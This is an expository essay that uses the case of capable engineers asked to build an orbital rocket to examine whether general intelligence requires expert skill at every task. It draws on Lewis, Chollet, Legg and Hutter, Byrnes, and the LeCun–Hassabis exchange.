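# Does general intelligence require skill at every task? The example of engineers who have never built a rocket

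## The question and the rocket example

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem. An ordinary adult who can cook a meal, follow an argument, read a map and pick up a new job has it, while a program that can only play chess does not, however well it plays. Psychologists also use the phrase for a statistical factor used to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. That factor concerns differences between people, not what a mind needs to count as general. Researchers who hope to build a machine with general intelligence call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

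There is no agreed theory of how much a mind must be able to do to count as general. A page on the website If Anyone Builds It, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, gives only a rough comparison, in which one mind is more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. By this measure people are more general than fruit flies, but it doesn't specify how wide the range has to be or whether a gap in it matters.

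The strictest answer is that general intelligence requires hyperproficiency, meaning expert-level proficiency at every task. Proficiency is how well a person or system can perform a task now. The rocket example is an argument against requiring hyperproficiency.

### The argument and the reply

Take a group of capable engineers who design bridges, pumps or circuit boards for a living. None of them has worked in aerospace. Their employer tells them to build a rocket, and by "rocket" the employer means a vehicle that can put a payload into orbit, since most engineers could manage a cardboard tube with a shop-bought motor. They would fail, the argument runs, and yet nobody would deny them general intelligence. In steps:

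1. If general intelligence requires hyperproficiency, then nobody who has general intelligence ever fails at a task for lack of skill.
2. Capable engineers with no aerospace background would fail to build a rocket, for lack of skill.
3. Those engineers have general intelligence.
4. Therefore general intelligence does not require hyperproficiency.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Hyperproficiency is a claim about every task, so a single task at which a generally intelligent agent fails refutes it. Anyone who doubts the rocket example can replace it with a conversation in a language the engineers never learned, or a violin concerto they would have to play tonight.

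This makes the conclusion hard to resist, but also modest. Someone who gives up hyperproficiency can still hold that general intelligence requires expert skill at nearly every task, at most paid work, or at no task in particular. The reasoning also doesn't work in reverse. Although one failure can refute a claim about all tasks, one success establishes very little. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. We credit a human chess champion with intelligence because we know that she had to learn the game, but a chess program may have reached the same level by a method that is no use for anything else.

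The usual reply is that good engineers would not sit down with what they happen to know and start welding. They would see what they lacked and go and get it:

1. A competent team would notice that it did not know how to build a rocket.
2. Having noticed, it would get the expertise, by reading, by taking advice or by hiring people who have built rockets.
3. With the expertise, it would build the rocket.
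4. Therefore a competent team would not fail.
5. Seeing what one lacks and getting it is part of general intelligence.
6. Therefore a team that failed would have shown a shortfall in general intelligence.

People who make the reply seldom state the fifth step, but without it the failure would show only that the team was bad at running projects. If the reply includes it, the defender of the rocket argument has to give up a premise. Either the engineers are competent in this sense and would not fail, or they would fail and we should be slower to call them generally intelligent.

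Saying that a competent team would look for expertise does not imply that general intelligence requires hyperproficiency, because it grants that the team starts without that expertise. A team can also get its engine by hiring a propulsion specialist, without its original members becoming experts in propulsion. The two parties can therefore agree that a generally intelligent agent may lack skills. They disagree about what we could infer about a team from its failure to build a rocket.

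Part of that disagreement comes from a change of task. In the argument, the engineers work only from what they know, while in the reply they have a library, a telephone and a hiring budget. They could easily fail without those resources and succeed with them.

### Closed, study and open versions

The philosopher David Lewis described this sort of slide in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). To say that something can happen, he wrote, is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines, often not very exactly, which facts count. An ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak Finnish if we count only those same facts about him, but he couldn't if we also count the fact that he had never been trained in it. Both statements about Lewis are true, and the error is to waver between them and treat the result as a contradiction.

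Whether the engineers can build a rocket likewise depends on what we hold fixed. Three settings matter in this example.

In the **closed version** of the task, the team may use only what its members already know. Failure shows that they are not currently proficient at building rockets. It doesn't show whether they could learn, because they had no chance to.

In the **study version**, the team also has time, the technical literature and test equipment, but no specialists. Failure now means that the team did not teach itself the job in the time it had, which is more interesting but harder to interpret. The members may learn slowly, or the time may have been too short for anyone. Some of what rocket builders know may also be tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully write down and which others learn mainly through practice and contact with them. In that case, even an excellent team could read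 everything in print and still fail.

In the **open version**, the team may also consult and hire specialists. A team that still fails may never have realised that it needed help, may have picked the wrong people because non-experts have trouble telling real experts from false ones (the novice-expert problem), or may have found the right people and ignored them. These failures all reflect on the team, so the charge in the reply is strongest here. But a team may also fail because no specialist would take the job or because the money ran out, and neither reflects on anyone's intelligence.

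Lewis's account needs one correction before it can be applied here. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, observes that if "compatible" means logically compatible, the account attributes abilities to people who lack them. A man can speak Finnish without ever having learned it and involve no logical contradiction, so Lewis would turn out to be able to speak it after all. Similarly, it is logically possible for untrained engineers to arrive at a working engine through a run of lucky guesses, but we would not say on that ground that they are able to build one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes a thin sense of ability, in which someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, from a fuller sense that requires control over the outcome. For each version of the rocket task, then, the question is whether the team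 would succeed with some reliability under the stated conditions. Bad luck can also make a capable team fail. Lewis remarks that we often fail at things we are able to do, and one lost rocket does not prove that its builders were incapable.

Some philosophers dislike making what someone can do relative to a choice of facts. Garrett reports James Van Cleve's complaint that Lewis can't plainly say whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape, all things considered. Judging the exchange about the engineers only requires both parties to keep to one version throughout, even if a reader may also want an absolute answer. In the closed version, the engineers fail and the reply is beside the point. The claim that they would fail is doubtful in the open version, so there the defender of the argument does better to change examples. He needs only one task, so he can choose one that nobody can hand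 over to a specialist, such as a violin concerto that the engineers have to play themselves.

### Three senses of "general"

Hyperproficiency concerns present performance, so the closed version is the right test of it. The reply concerns what people can learn to do. Skill acquisition means becoming proficient, by study, practice or instruction, at a task one could not do before. A person may have little proficiency at a task and still acquire it quickly, while someone who has done one job superbly for thirty years can be unable to adjust to another.

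Ordinary usage blurs the two because "proficient" suggests someone who is already skilled. *Modeling Proficiency with Implicit User Representations* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "well advanced in an art, occupation, or branch of knowledge", and places expertise a stage higher, as distinct mastery that takes deliberate practice to reach. Hyperproficiency requires that higher stage in every field at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers hold that skills differ from other abilities because people need practice both to develop and to maintain them. If they are right, no creature with a limited number of hours in the day could be hyperproficient, because it would not have time even to maintain every skill.

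*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a skill as the ability to achieve a specific goal under specific known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills for achieving goals under previously unknown conditions. By those definitions, an engineer who doesn't know rocketry lacks a skill, but that lack doesn't measure her intelligence.

People who argue about the rocket use "general" in at least three senses, usually without announcing which.

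General intelligence can mean being *good at everything*, or hyperproficiency. The engineers' failure in the closed version is enough to show that they lack it. (Universal intelligence is still more demanding and means performing well in every possible environment, or on average over all of them.) Those who hold that all intelligence is specialised tend to take "general" to mean hyperproficient, and they deny that the engineers, or any other people, are generally intelligent. The rocket argument does not work against them, because it relies on the assumption that the engineers are generally intelligent.

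Some people measure generality by whether someone is already good at many things. For them, the failed rocket is one gap in what may otherwise be a long and respectable record. No single example can show how many gaps a record can have before it stops being general.

People who identify generality with skill acquisition take general intelligence to mean being able to become good at many things. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes a generally intelligent agent as one that can pick up new competencies in any domain and use them, given enough time and information. The closed version of the rocket example withholds both time and information, so failure there cannot count against anyone's general intelligence in this sense. Failure in the study version may count, because that version supplies some of each.

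The open version fits this third sense less well than it seems to. If a specialist teaches the engineers to design a combustion chamber, the specialist is a source of information and the engineers acquire a new skill. If they instead pay the specialist to design the chamber while they work on the wiring, they get a chamber but do not learn to design one. Both approaches satisfy the reply, which requires only that the team obtain the expertise and build the rocket. Bakshi's definition does not settle whether the ability to get things done through other people is part of general intelligence or one more skill that an intelligent person might lack.

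### A team and a single mind

The difficulty arises because the example is about a team, while the conclusion is about minds. A mind that lacks a skill has to learn it or do without, but a team can also hire someone who has it. The team then becomes proficient at something new, even though none of its existing members has learned anything.

So how we interpret a successful launch depends largely on whom we count as part of the team. Chollet runs into the same problem with software. A program may handle a situation it has never met because its developer foresaw the situation and built in the answer. Chollet therefore distinguishes the ability to handle what is new to the system from the ability to handle what is new to both the system and its developer, and he notes that the two are the same if we count the developer as part of the system. If we count only the original engineers as the team,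 a successful launch is evidence that they can find good specialists and work with them. If we also count the specialists they hired, rocketry was never new to the team, and the launch is little evidence of how the team copes with the unfamiliar.

Philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two teams with identical members and habits would have the same narrow abilities, even if one were in a city full of rocket companies and the other in a country with none. But in the open version of the example, the first team may well succeed while the second fails.

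Replacing the team with a single engineer does not fix the example. One bridge designer would certainly fail to build an orbital rocket, but one aerospace engineer would probably fail too, because the work is too much for one person and covers too many specialities. The failure would therefore not specifically show a lack of skill. A team could handle the amount of work, but then it is less obvious what has the general intelligence. We readily attribute it to each engineer, but Chollet remarks that people decline to call companies, markets and science as an institution intelligent because they are not sufficiently human-like, even though they fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence. A team can also fail in ways that have no close counterpart in one person, such as when nobody listens to the member who sees the problem because that member is too junior.

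The contrast has limits, because no human mind is self-sufficient either. Bakshi argues that even an intelligence described in the singular needs other people to pass knowledge on, and institutions and incentives to support the use of that knowledge. In the closed version, the bridge designer gets no help from anyone once the task begins, but she keeps everything she learned from teachers and textbooks before then, including calculus.

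## Generality as the ability to acquire skills

In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, distinguishes two meanings of "general". It can mean "not specific", as in the claim that Boston has nice weather in general, which one thunderstorm doesn't disprove. It can also mean "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem, which fails if there is a single counterexample. Byrnes wants the "general" in AGI to have the first meaning. In that sense, the engineers' ignorance of rockets doesn't show that they lack general intelligence.

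"Not specific" is a negative definition, and a mind could meet it by being slightly competent at many things. Byrnes defines generality more definitely, by what an agent does when it meets a task it can't do.

### Building what does the task

Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, told an interviewer that no system would ever do everything people might want, from protein folding to managing traffic. Byrnes suspected that Richards was picturing a fancier version of existing programs. A very competent person who did not know how to work out a protein's shape would download AlphaFold, a program that predicts it. If AlphaFold did not exist yet, she would read the textbooks and papers and try to invent it. Byrnes argues that an AI as general as that person would do the same.

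He then adds "building a system for" before each item on Richards's list. One mind that could build systems to fold proteins, direct traffic and manufacture new materials is easier to believe in than one that does all of these things itself.

Byrnes's test case is the young John von Neumann, a mathematician who also made major contributions to physics, economics and computing. Byrnes asks whether von Neumann could build a first-rate system for predicting the shapes of proteins if he had thirty years, a large computer and the whole literature of biology, chemistry, physics and machine learning. He then asks whether von Neumann could build a robot traffic guard if he instead had the robotics and transport literature, a laboratory and money for technicians. Finally, he asks whether von Neumann could set up a modern factory for new materials with the literature on chemical engineering, finance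 and management, and enough money to buy land and hire people. Byrnes answers "maybe" each time. These answers don't prove what von Neumann would have managed, but they make it much less obvious that such feats are impossible.

Byrnes explains the examples by distinguishing downstream tasks from upstream ones. Folding proteins, directing traffic and producing chemicals are downstream tasks, and expertise in one seems useless for the others. The upstream task is figuring out what kind of system would do the job and then building it, which takes many of the same abilities whatever the job is. To illustrate, he suggests asking any successful startup founder to list everything they have had to figure out.

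The founders are weak evidence because only those who succeeded are asked the question. Von Neumann is also an odd stand-in for ordinary engineers, since hardly anyone would have general intelligence if it required his gifts. But the argument needs only the claim that upstream work in different fields has more in common than downstream work does, which is plausible for engineers. A bridge designer may never have sized a combustion chamber, but she has turned a vague request into a list of requirements, looked up how other people met similar ones, and built a small version and broken it to find its weak points. We would need evidence about real learners, rather than thought experiments about von Neumann, to know how quickly such habits let people learn a new field.

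### Calling on other people

The help von Neumann gets varies across the three cases. For the proteins he has books and a computer, roughly as in the study version of the rocket task. For the factory he can hire whomever he likes, as in the open version, so Byrnes is crediting him with work that other people do.

Richards had noted that a society is good at both art and science because it calls on different people for each, and had wondered how far anyone would call such an arrangement an AGI. Byrnes says he absolutely would. If an AI with von Neumann's talents couldn't write advertising copy, it could train another AI with the talents of David Ogilvy, the advertising executive, and ask it for help. In a 2024 follow-up, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Byrnes asks readers to imagine giving an AI seed capital and asking it to found a company, which human founders do without doing every job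 themselves.

For Byrnes, a general system may call on specialists, but it must also be able to find or build new tools and specialists when the ones it has are not enough. Without this condition, a switchboard that passed chess questions to a chess program and protein questions to AlphaFold would seem to qualify as general, even though it could not handle a question that none of its specialists covers.

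Bakshi's definition left it unclear whether getting things done through other people is part of general intelligence. Byrnes includes it. A team that found the right propulsion engineers and worked well with them would have shown generality even if no original member ever learned to design an engine. The same goes for using machines. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales, though only inside metal shells they designed. It would be strange to leave those shells out when describing what human intelligence can do.

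A commenter on Byrnes's post describes the same ability in their own thinking. When a task is unlike anything they have seen, they first find and study some "training data", meaning examples and information to learn from, rather than expecting to leap to the answer. Noticing that they lack this data and getting it is, they write, "the only mechanism by which I even am a general intelligence". They add that other people may be able to solve problems far from anything those people have met, a skill the commenter lacks.

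The commenter distinguishes two abilities that are both called "learning": getting a lot out of the information at hand, and recognising that it is inadequate and looking for more. An engineer could learn brilliantly from the books on her desk and never notice that the important one is missing. Only the first ability helps in the closed version of the rocket task, but the usual reply to the rocket argument depends heavily on the second.

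### How general people are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not think that people are fully general. If they were, he said in a podcast interview, they would be as good at coding as they are at football, throwing things or running. He imagined a more general mind that could reprogram itself a little when it met something unfamiliar, and become as well adapted to that as to anything else. By this standard, a fully general mind may still have to adapt to a new task, but it must end up as good at that task as at any other.

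Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, replies that people are rather good at reprogramming themselves. They can't change their learning process much, but they can change what they learn from. Someone who faces an unfamiliar problem can read a book about it, talk to other people or run experiments. Pope argues that evolution gave humans a learning process biased towards what was useful to their ancestors, rather than a fixed stock of ancestral skills. He compares it with the transformer, a neural network design that researchers developed for language. With almost no changes, the same design could learn to recognise images, process audio and play games.

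Pope and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Pope accepts that the bias exists, and Yudkowsky's remark is consistent with people being able to learn to code. A learner may be able to make progress in every field and still find some fields much harder than others. They disagree about how much these differences in difficulty matter, and neither offers a measurement of them.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make a similar argument on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their 2025 book. They say human intelligence is not universal, since people can't seem to learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. But they consider human learning immensely more general than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess. They suggest judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. They also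 admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they cannot quantify environments and challenges well enough to turn their comparison into a definition.

### A score over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had tried to quantify a closely related idea. They condensed a large collection of definitions into one, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed it as an equation.

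In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins favour heads, two may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and switch. The player isn't told beforehand whether the coins are fair and has to find out by playing, so the measure takes learning into account.

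The equation is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of environments that count, namely all those whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
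- **V(π, μ)** is the agent's expected value in that environment, or the total reward it would collect on average from the first turn onwards. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
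- **Σ** is the instruction to add up the results, and **Υ(π)**, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A does very well in two of them and fails completely in the third, while agent B is passable in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
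|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.675** | **0.525** |

A's total is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0 = 0.675, and B's is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525, so A is more intelligent by this measure even though it scores zero in one environment. Failing in an environment can lower an agent's score by at most that environment's weight, which is about a billionth for a complexity of thirty bits. If we could write down the building of an orbital rocket as an environment, it would surely take far more than thirty bits, and failure there would hardly change the score. An agent can therefore have gaps in its abilities and still score high on universal intelligence in this averaged form, whereas hyperproficiency allows no gaps.

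The measure penalizes failures in simple environments more than failures in complex ones. Deep Blue scores very low because it fails in even the simplest environments outside chess. If agent A had failed in the simplest of the three environments and scored 0.9 in the other two, its total would have dropped to 0.3375, well below B's.

The choice of what counts as simple therefore matters, and it is not entirely objective. The shortest program for an environment depends on the reference machine that runs the program. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, although they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. In the example above, a machine that swapped the weights of the simplest and most complex environments would put B ahead.

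Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A sensible person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would get no credit in an intelligence test. The weights are meant to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Critics of that appeal can't just drop the weights, because there are infinitely many environments and no way to weight them all equally. Even over a finite set, equal weights would be subject to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on average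 over all possible problems.

A more practical problem is that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every input. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", so a calculation can approach the true value but may not reach it in any finite time. This makes it hard to build a test from the measure, and nobody can cite an exact score to show that the engineers are generally intelligent. People might not score well anyway. Legg and Hutter note that the human brain is quite specialised, since much of it processes information from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

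### What a skill costs to acquire

Legg and Hutter reward fast learning, since an agent that wastes its early turns loses the reward available in them. But they judge an agent purely by what it does, and say they would not care if a successful agent turned out to be an unfeasibly large look-up table of answers worked out in advance.

Chollet's central complaint is that developers can "buy" skill by giving a system unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Such a system can reach any level at a task without being able to cope with anything else. We therefore can't infer much about its intelligence from its skill unless we know how much knowledge and practice it was given. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns that knowledge and practice into new skills.

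His definition uses four concepts besides skill. The *scope* is the range of tasks on which we judge the system. Its *priors* are what it knows or is disposed to do before it starts, and its *experience* is the practice and information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it has already met. A system is more intelligent if it reaches a higher level of skill across the scope with less prior knowledge and less experience, in situations less like the ones it trained on.

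*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the core of this ability as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that it took. Imagine two bridge engineers who both pass the same examination in rocket propulsion, one after 200 hours of study and the other after 800. They now have the same skill, so if they started from the same place, the first learned four times as efficiently. But suppose she had spent two years on gas turbines early in her career. Those years have to be counted too, and it isn't clear how much, because nobody has a way to convert years of half-forgotten turbine work into hours of study.

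Chollet's solution is to choose tasks on which people and machines can start with the same knowledge. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, presupposes only knowledge close to what humans have from birth. This is a sensible way to compare learners in the laboratory, but rocket engineering has no such common starting point.

The distinction between skill and intelligence holds despite these difficulties. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates it with two women who move to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she has memorised, and anyone who timed only those journeys would then rank her first. Beth's advantage appears when both have to drive to an address they have never visited. Likewise, we can learn how good a rocket team is at its ordinary work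 by watching it do that work, but we learn much less about what it would do if asked to build a bridge.

An early version of this view appeared in 1950, when Alan Turing proposed that a machine might learn as a child does. Chollet contrasts this approach with Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. By Minsky's definition, a chess program succeeds if it plays good chess. Chollet answers that the program need not be intelligent, since the programmers used their own intelligence to produce it. He thinks the human mind is probably neither a blank slate nor a collection of special-purpose programs.

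Intelligence may not be only a matter of efficiency. Legg and Hutter argue that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This argument is stronger against measuring efficiency in computing power than against Chollet, who is mainly concerned with prior knowledge and practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, raises a more general doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to efficient skill acquisition, though such efficiency is clearly one manifestation of it. That seems right, since someone who learns a field slowly but comes to understand it better than anyone before her has not shown less intelligence than someone who learned the basics faster.

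Chollet and Byrnes would also judge the open version of the rocket task differently. Byrnes would credit the engineers with generality for finding specialists and using them well. On Chollet's measure, if we count a specialist with twenty years in propulsion as part of the team, we must also count her years of experience, and the team's success may then be rather inefficient. If we leave her out, we don't have to count those years, but we must also exclude her propulsion design from what the team achieved.

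### What would count against generality

If generality is the ability to acquire skills, its defenders can excuse any failure by saying that the agent has not learned the task *yet*. Bakshi's definition makes this excuse easy because it assumes enough time and information, so after any failure someone can reply that the agent had too little of one or the other. Allowing von Neumann thirty years leaves nearly as much room for the excuse.

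Without limits on time and materials, the definition would also include agents that nobody considers intelligent. For example, a machine could print every possible blueprint, shortest first, building and testing each design. It would eventually build a working rocket without learning anything about rockets, and it could build anything else for which there was a test in the same way.

A test of generality works best if it sets limits on time, data and help before it begins. An agent then shows generality by reaching a stated level of skill within those limits at tasks it has not prepared for. An agent that falls short fails the test, even if it could reach that level later, because the claim being tested was that it could do so within the limits.

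The length of a test can decide which agent looks like the better learner, as a calculation by Legg and Hutter shows. One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 on every turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 on every turn after that. After 100 turns, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at turn 640 and then stays ahead. Someone who stopped the test at turn 100 would call the second agent a poor learner, while someone who waited until turn 1,000 would prefer it. Both would be right about what they tested, so a verdict on either agent means little without the number of turns.

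Limits on data exclude the blueprint machine, which needs an absurd number of trials, and reveal when a learner can master a new field only by repeating every error others have made in it. Limits on help matter just as much. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. If we ignored the reworking, Deep Blue would appear to have adapted on its own. Similarly, the engineers may hire a propulsion specialist, but they must work out for themselves that they need one.

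Any particular time limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a hostile judge could set one that no human would meet. A fair judge can reduce this problem by comparing the team with similar ones. If several other teams with similar backgrounds, budgets and access to information learned the work in four years, a team that has not learned it in eight has a poor record, whatever the ideal limit is. If no team has ever learned it in four years, failure at four years reflects the difficulty of the task. The judge can also look at progress, since a team whose tests improve every few months has a better claim to need only more time than one that has been getting the same result since the second year.

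A single failure seldom proves that someone lacks ability. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers you a series of ten-dollar notes. You win the note each time you say "yes", until the thirteenth "yes", when he shoots you. A bright player who spots the pattern keeps saying "yes", which is the better choice on the evidence, and dies. A dim player who misses the pattern might say "no" and live. Similarly, a rocket can fail because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. For this reason, Legg and Hutter use expected reward over many environments, while people judging real teams have to settle for several projects.

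A lack of motivation can also hide what someone is able to learn. The commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that even an unmotivated undergraduate who wants to finish a project with as little effort as possible may have general intelligence. If such a student learns nothing about rockets in a year, we have found out little about what the student could have learned. Legg and Hutter make the related point that we could not observe the intelligence of an agent with no goal. So a fair test has to give the team both the means and a reason to succeed.

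With those conditions in place, the view rules out some claims to generality. A person counts as less general if she learns well in her own field but makes no progress in others that comparable people pick up with the same effort. A team counts as less general if it has the money, the telephone and five years but never finds out that it needs a propulsion engineer. The view also implies that some human limits are real limits on generality. If no amount of practice lets a person play chess unaided as well as the best programs, then it is false to say that she just can't do it yet, although she can still download and use one of those programs.

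## The view that all intelligence is specialised

A more radical reading of the rocket example is that no mind, human or artificial, is general, and that the engineers' ignorance of rockets is one small sign of this. Replying that they could learn doesn't help. Rockets came to mind as an example because some people have already learned to build them, and the same goes for playing violin concertos and speaking Finnish. If we judge the reach of human learning only by what people have already learned, it will seem wide however narrow it is.

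The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. He gave his reasons in *Yann LeCun*, an interview on the AI Podcast, starting with a thought experiment about sight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that reconnects the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still arrives, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene now end up far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons mostly connect to others close by. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other children.

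LeCun then counts the rules a visual system might have to learn. If each fibre is either on or off, a million fibres can form 2^1,000,000 patterns. A rule that sorts these patterns into "yes" and "no" assigns an answer to each one, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 2^1,000,000. (The published transcript gives 2^1,000,000 for both.) Three fibres, for example, allow 8 patterns and 256 rules. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of the rules for a million fibres, and LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

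LeCun says we don't notice this because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. He compares us to a physicist who describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. These numbers leave out the position and momentum of each molecule, and physicists call what they don't know about the molecules entropy. LeCun thinks there may be strong structure in how the molecules move that our brains can't perceive.

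The count of rules is weak evidence of specialisation, because nearly all of those rules have no pattern, and the shortest way to state one is to list its answers. No mind or machine could learn such a rule without seeing nearly all of its answers, so this limit is not peculiar to humans. The scrambled nerve is better evidence, because the scrambled picture keeps every regularity of the original, and a learner with different wiring could find them. An artificial neural network that connects every input to every unit in its next layer does equally well with scrambled and unscrambled pictures. On ordinary pictures, though, it usually needs more examples than a network with local connections. Local wiring makes some things easier to learn and others harder, which is a form of specialisation.

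### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun returned to the subject in December 2025 on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, saying that people are bad at it because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes him as saying that we think of ourselves as general because we are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many that we can't imagine.

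Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he argued that, in theory, a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Such an architecture is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He wrote that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. On the chess example, he replied that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, may not play perfectly, but people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

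Hassabis is right that LeCun's examples set a very high standard. Chess is evidence against people's general intelligence only if we compare them with the best machines. Someone can learn chess and many other games and still lose to a machine at each. Sullivan reports that many researchers in AI and neuroscience answer LeCun similarly, saying that people need not be the best at everything to be generalists, especially when compared with a calculator.

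The appeal to Turing machines is weaker. A home computer could also run any program if it had enough memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm by following its instructions, but the engineers have to work out how to build a rocket themselves. If "enough time" is allowed, a machine that prints and tests every possible blueprint would also count as intelligent.

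The 747 is a better argument because people with finite brains built it in a few years. LeCun could reply that it supports his view, since it took thousands of specialists and no single person could have built it. But those specialists had to learn their specialities, and many could have gone into shipbuilding or medicine instead. Anyone who thinks people are very specialised has to explain how the same kind of brain can learn aircraft engineering, shipbuilding or medicine.

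### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's allies often support his view with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in 1997. A similar result holds for learning, and three mushrooms are enough to show how it works. Each mushroom, A, B or C, is either edible ("yes") or poisonous ("no"). A learner finds out about A and B and has to guess C. One learner always guesses that C is the same as B, and another always guesses the opposite. There are eight ways to label the three mushrooms:

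| A | B | C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight labelings, and a cleverer one would do no better. Whatever labels the learner has seen for A and B, exactly two labelings fit, one with C edible and one with C poisonous, so any guess about C is right in one and wrong in the other. More mushrooms or more computing power would not help, as long as we score the learner only on mushrooms it hasn't seen and count every labeling equally.

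Counting every labeling equally is a strong assumption, because it means that what has happened so far is no guide to what comes next. Suppose mushrooms growing together are often of one kind, so that "all edible" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six labelings have 1/12 each. The first learner is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the second with probability 1/3. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this patch because the labelings aren't equally likely.

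The problems people face are much more like the second patch. Heated metal expands in both bridges and rocket engines, so engineers who know how it behaves in one already know something useful about the other. If every possible set of physical laws were equally likely to hold tomorrow, building bridges would not prepare engineers for any task, including building more bridges.

A learner that exploits such regularities does badly in worlds without them, so it is specialised in a sense. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, one reader notes that Marcus Hutter avoided the theorem's conclusion by assuming that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones. Someone points out in reply that any version of his method that a real computer could run would still do very badly in a few rare worlds. But a speciality in worlds with simple regularities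 covers physics, cooking and most of what anyone would want to learn.

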